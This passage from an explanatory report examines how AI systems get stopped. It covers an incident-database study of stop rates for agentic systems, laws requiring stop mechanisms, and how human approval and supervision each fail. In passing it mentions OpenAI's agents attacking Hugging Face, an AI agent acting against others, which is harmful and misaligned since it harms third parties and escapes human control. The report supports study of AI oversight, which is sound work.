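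The higher stop rate does not show that people supervise agentic systems better. Perez counted the Tempe crash as a stop because Uber suspended its test programme afterwards, although the crash had already killed Elaine Herzberg. When a patrol robot ran into a child in a shopping centre, Perez counted no stop, even though the centre took its robots out of service within days. The stated rule is that withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, and it is hard to see how both decisions follow from it. Crashes also attract attention, and regulators can suspend a robotaxi company's permit, so agentic systems may be easier to withdraw after an accident.

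No stop was available in 35 of the 82 agentic cases where the system was not stopped, and in 30 of those 35 the missing element was technical. Fifteen of the 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. In the other 47 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it, so better switches alone would not have helped. The figure of 47 may be too high, because the two AI models often disagreed about whether a stop had been available, and Perez's rule for unresolved disputes was to assume that it had.

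The database contains only reported incidents, so it probably misses many cases in which someone stopped a system before it did harm. The 80% figure therefore does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. The snapshot dates from May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' labels for what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, and their labels for whether a stop was feasible matched in 60%. Their labels for autonomy matched less often than those for what had stopped the system, which weakens the comparison between agentic and other systems. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases where the labels matched and changed five, so matching labels were not always right. A further rule automatically classified deepfakes and similar content as lacking a legal remedy,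 which raised the count of legal gaps.

### Laws that require a way to stop

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding duties or powers to stop AI systems or their use. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for halting a system in operation. The other four mainly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it.

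The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system's stop button to leave the system in a "safe state", but does not define that state. If an organisation has reason to think a high-risk system it uses poses a risk, it must suspend the system. Under the Act, public authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled, but cannot order anyone to press the stop button. Vietnam's law allows state agencies to require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. None of the forty documents specifies the order for shutting down an agent's parts or who may approve a restart.

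The survey understates sector-specific law because it excludes rules for existing activities that now use AI, such as the EU's requirement that trading firms have a kill function. A hospital or lender that buys a general-purpose agent has less specific rules to follow.

In July 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which has not become law. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident. Perez wants emergency powers to also cover cloud providers and other infrastructure companies, but wants the powers to be time-limited and their use promptly reviewed. These limits and reviews matter because stopping a system unnecessarily can also do harm, especially if hospitals or utilities depend on it.

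### Choosing between approval and supervision

An organisation can compare the two arrangements by how each one fails.

| Problem | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | The action waits, perhaps harmfully | The system continues and an error can grow |
| There are too many cases | The reviewer approves without checking | Alarms wait too long |
| The error looks normal | The reviewer approves it | No alarm sounds |
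| The harm is immediate and permanent | Refusal can prevent it | A stop comes too late |
| The action cannot wait | Approval is too slow | The system can act, within preset limits |

The hospital agent from the approval example moves 140 urgent appointments in a ten-hour day, and checking each takes two minutes. If the agent moved them first and a clerk checked them afterwards, each change would wait less than two minutes on average for its check, according to the queue formula, so the hospital could correct a mistake before the patient missed treatment. The clerk would do as much work as before, but the agent would no longer have to wait. However, if the clerk left for the afternoon, wrong changes would stand. Under an approval rule, the requests would pile up and someone would probably notice.

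The hospital could still require approval for prescriptions, check only a sample of filed letters, and set fixed limits on everything the agent does. If appointment checks began to take longer than an hour, the agent could automatically go back to asking before it acts.

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including banking, defence and aviation. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an organisation should match the authority it gives an AI system to its own ability to test, contain and oversee that system. Too much authority creates danger, while too little causes needless delay. An organisation could begin by comparing how long its alarms go unanswered with how long its staff have to undo the action that triggered them.
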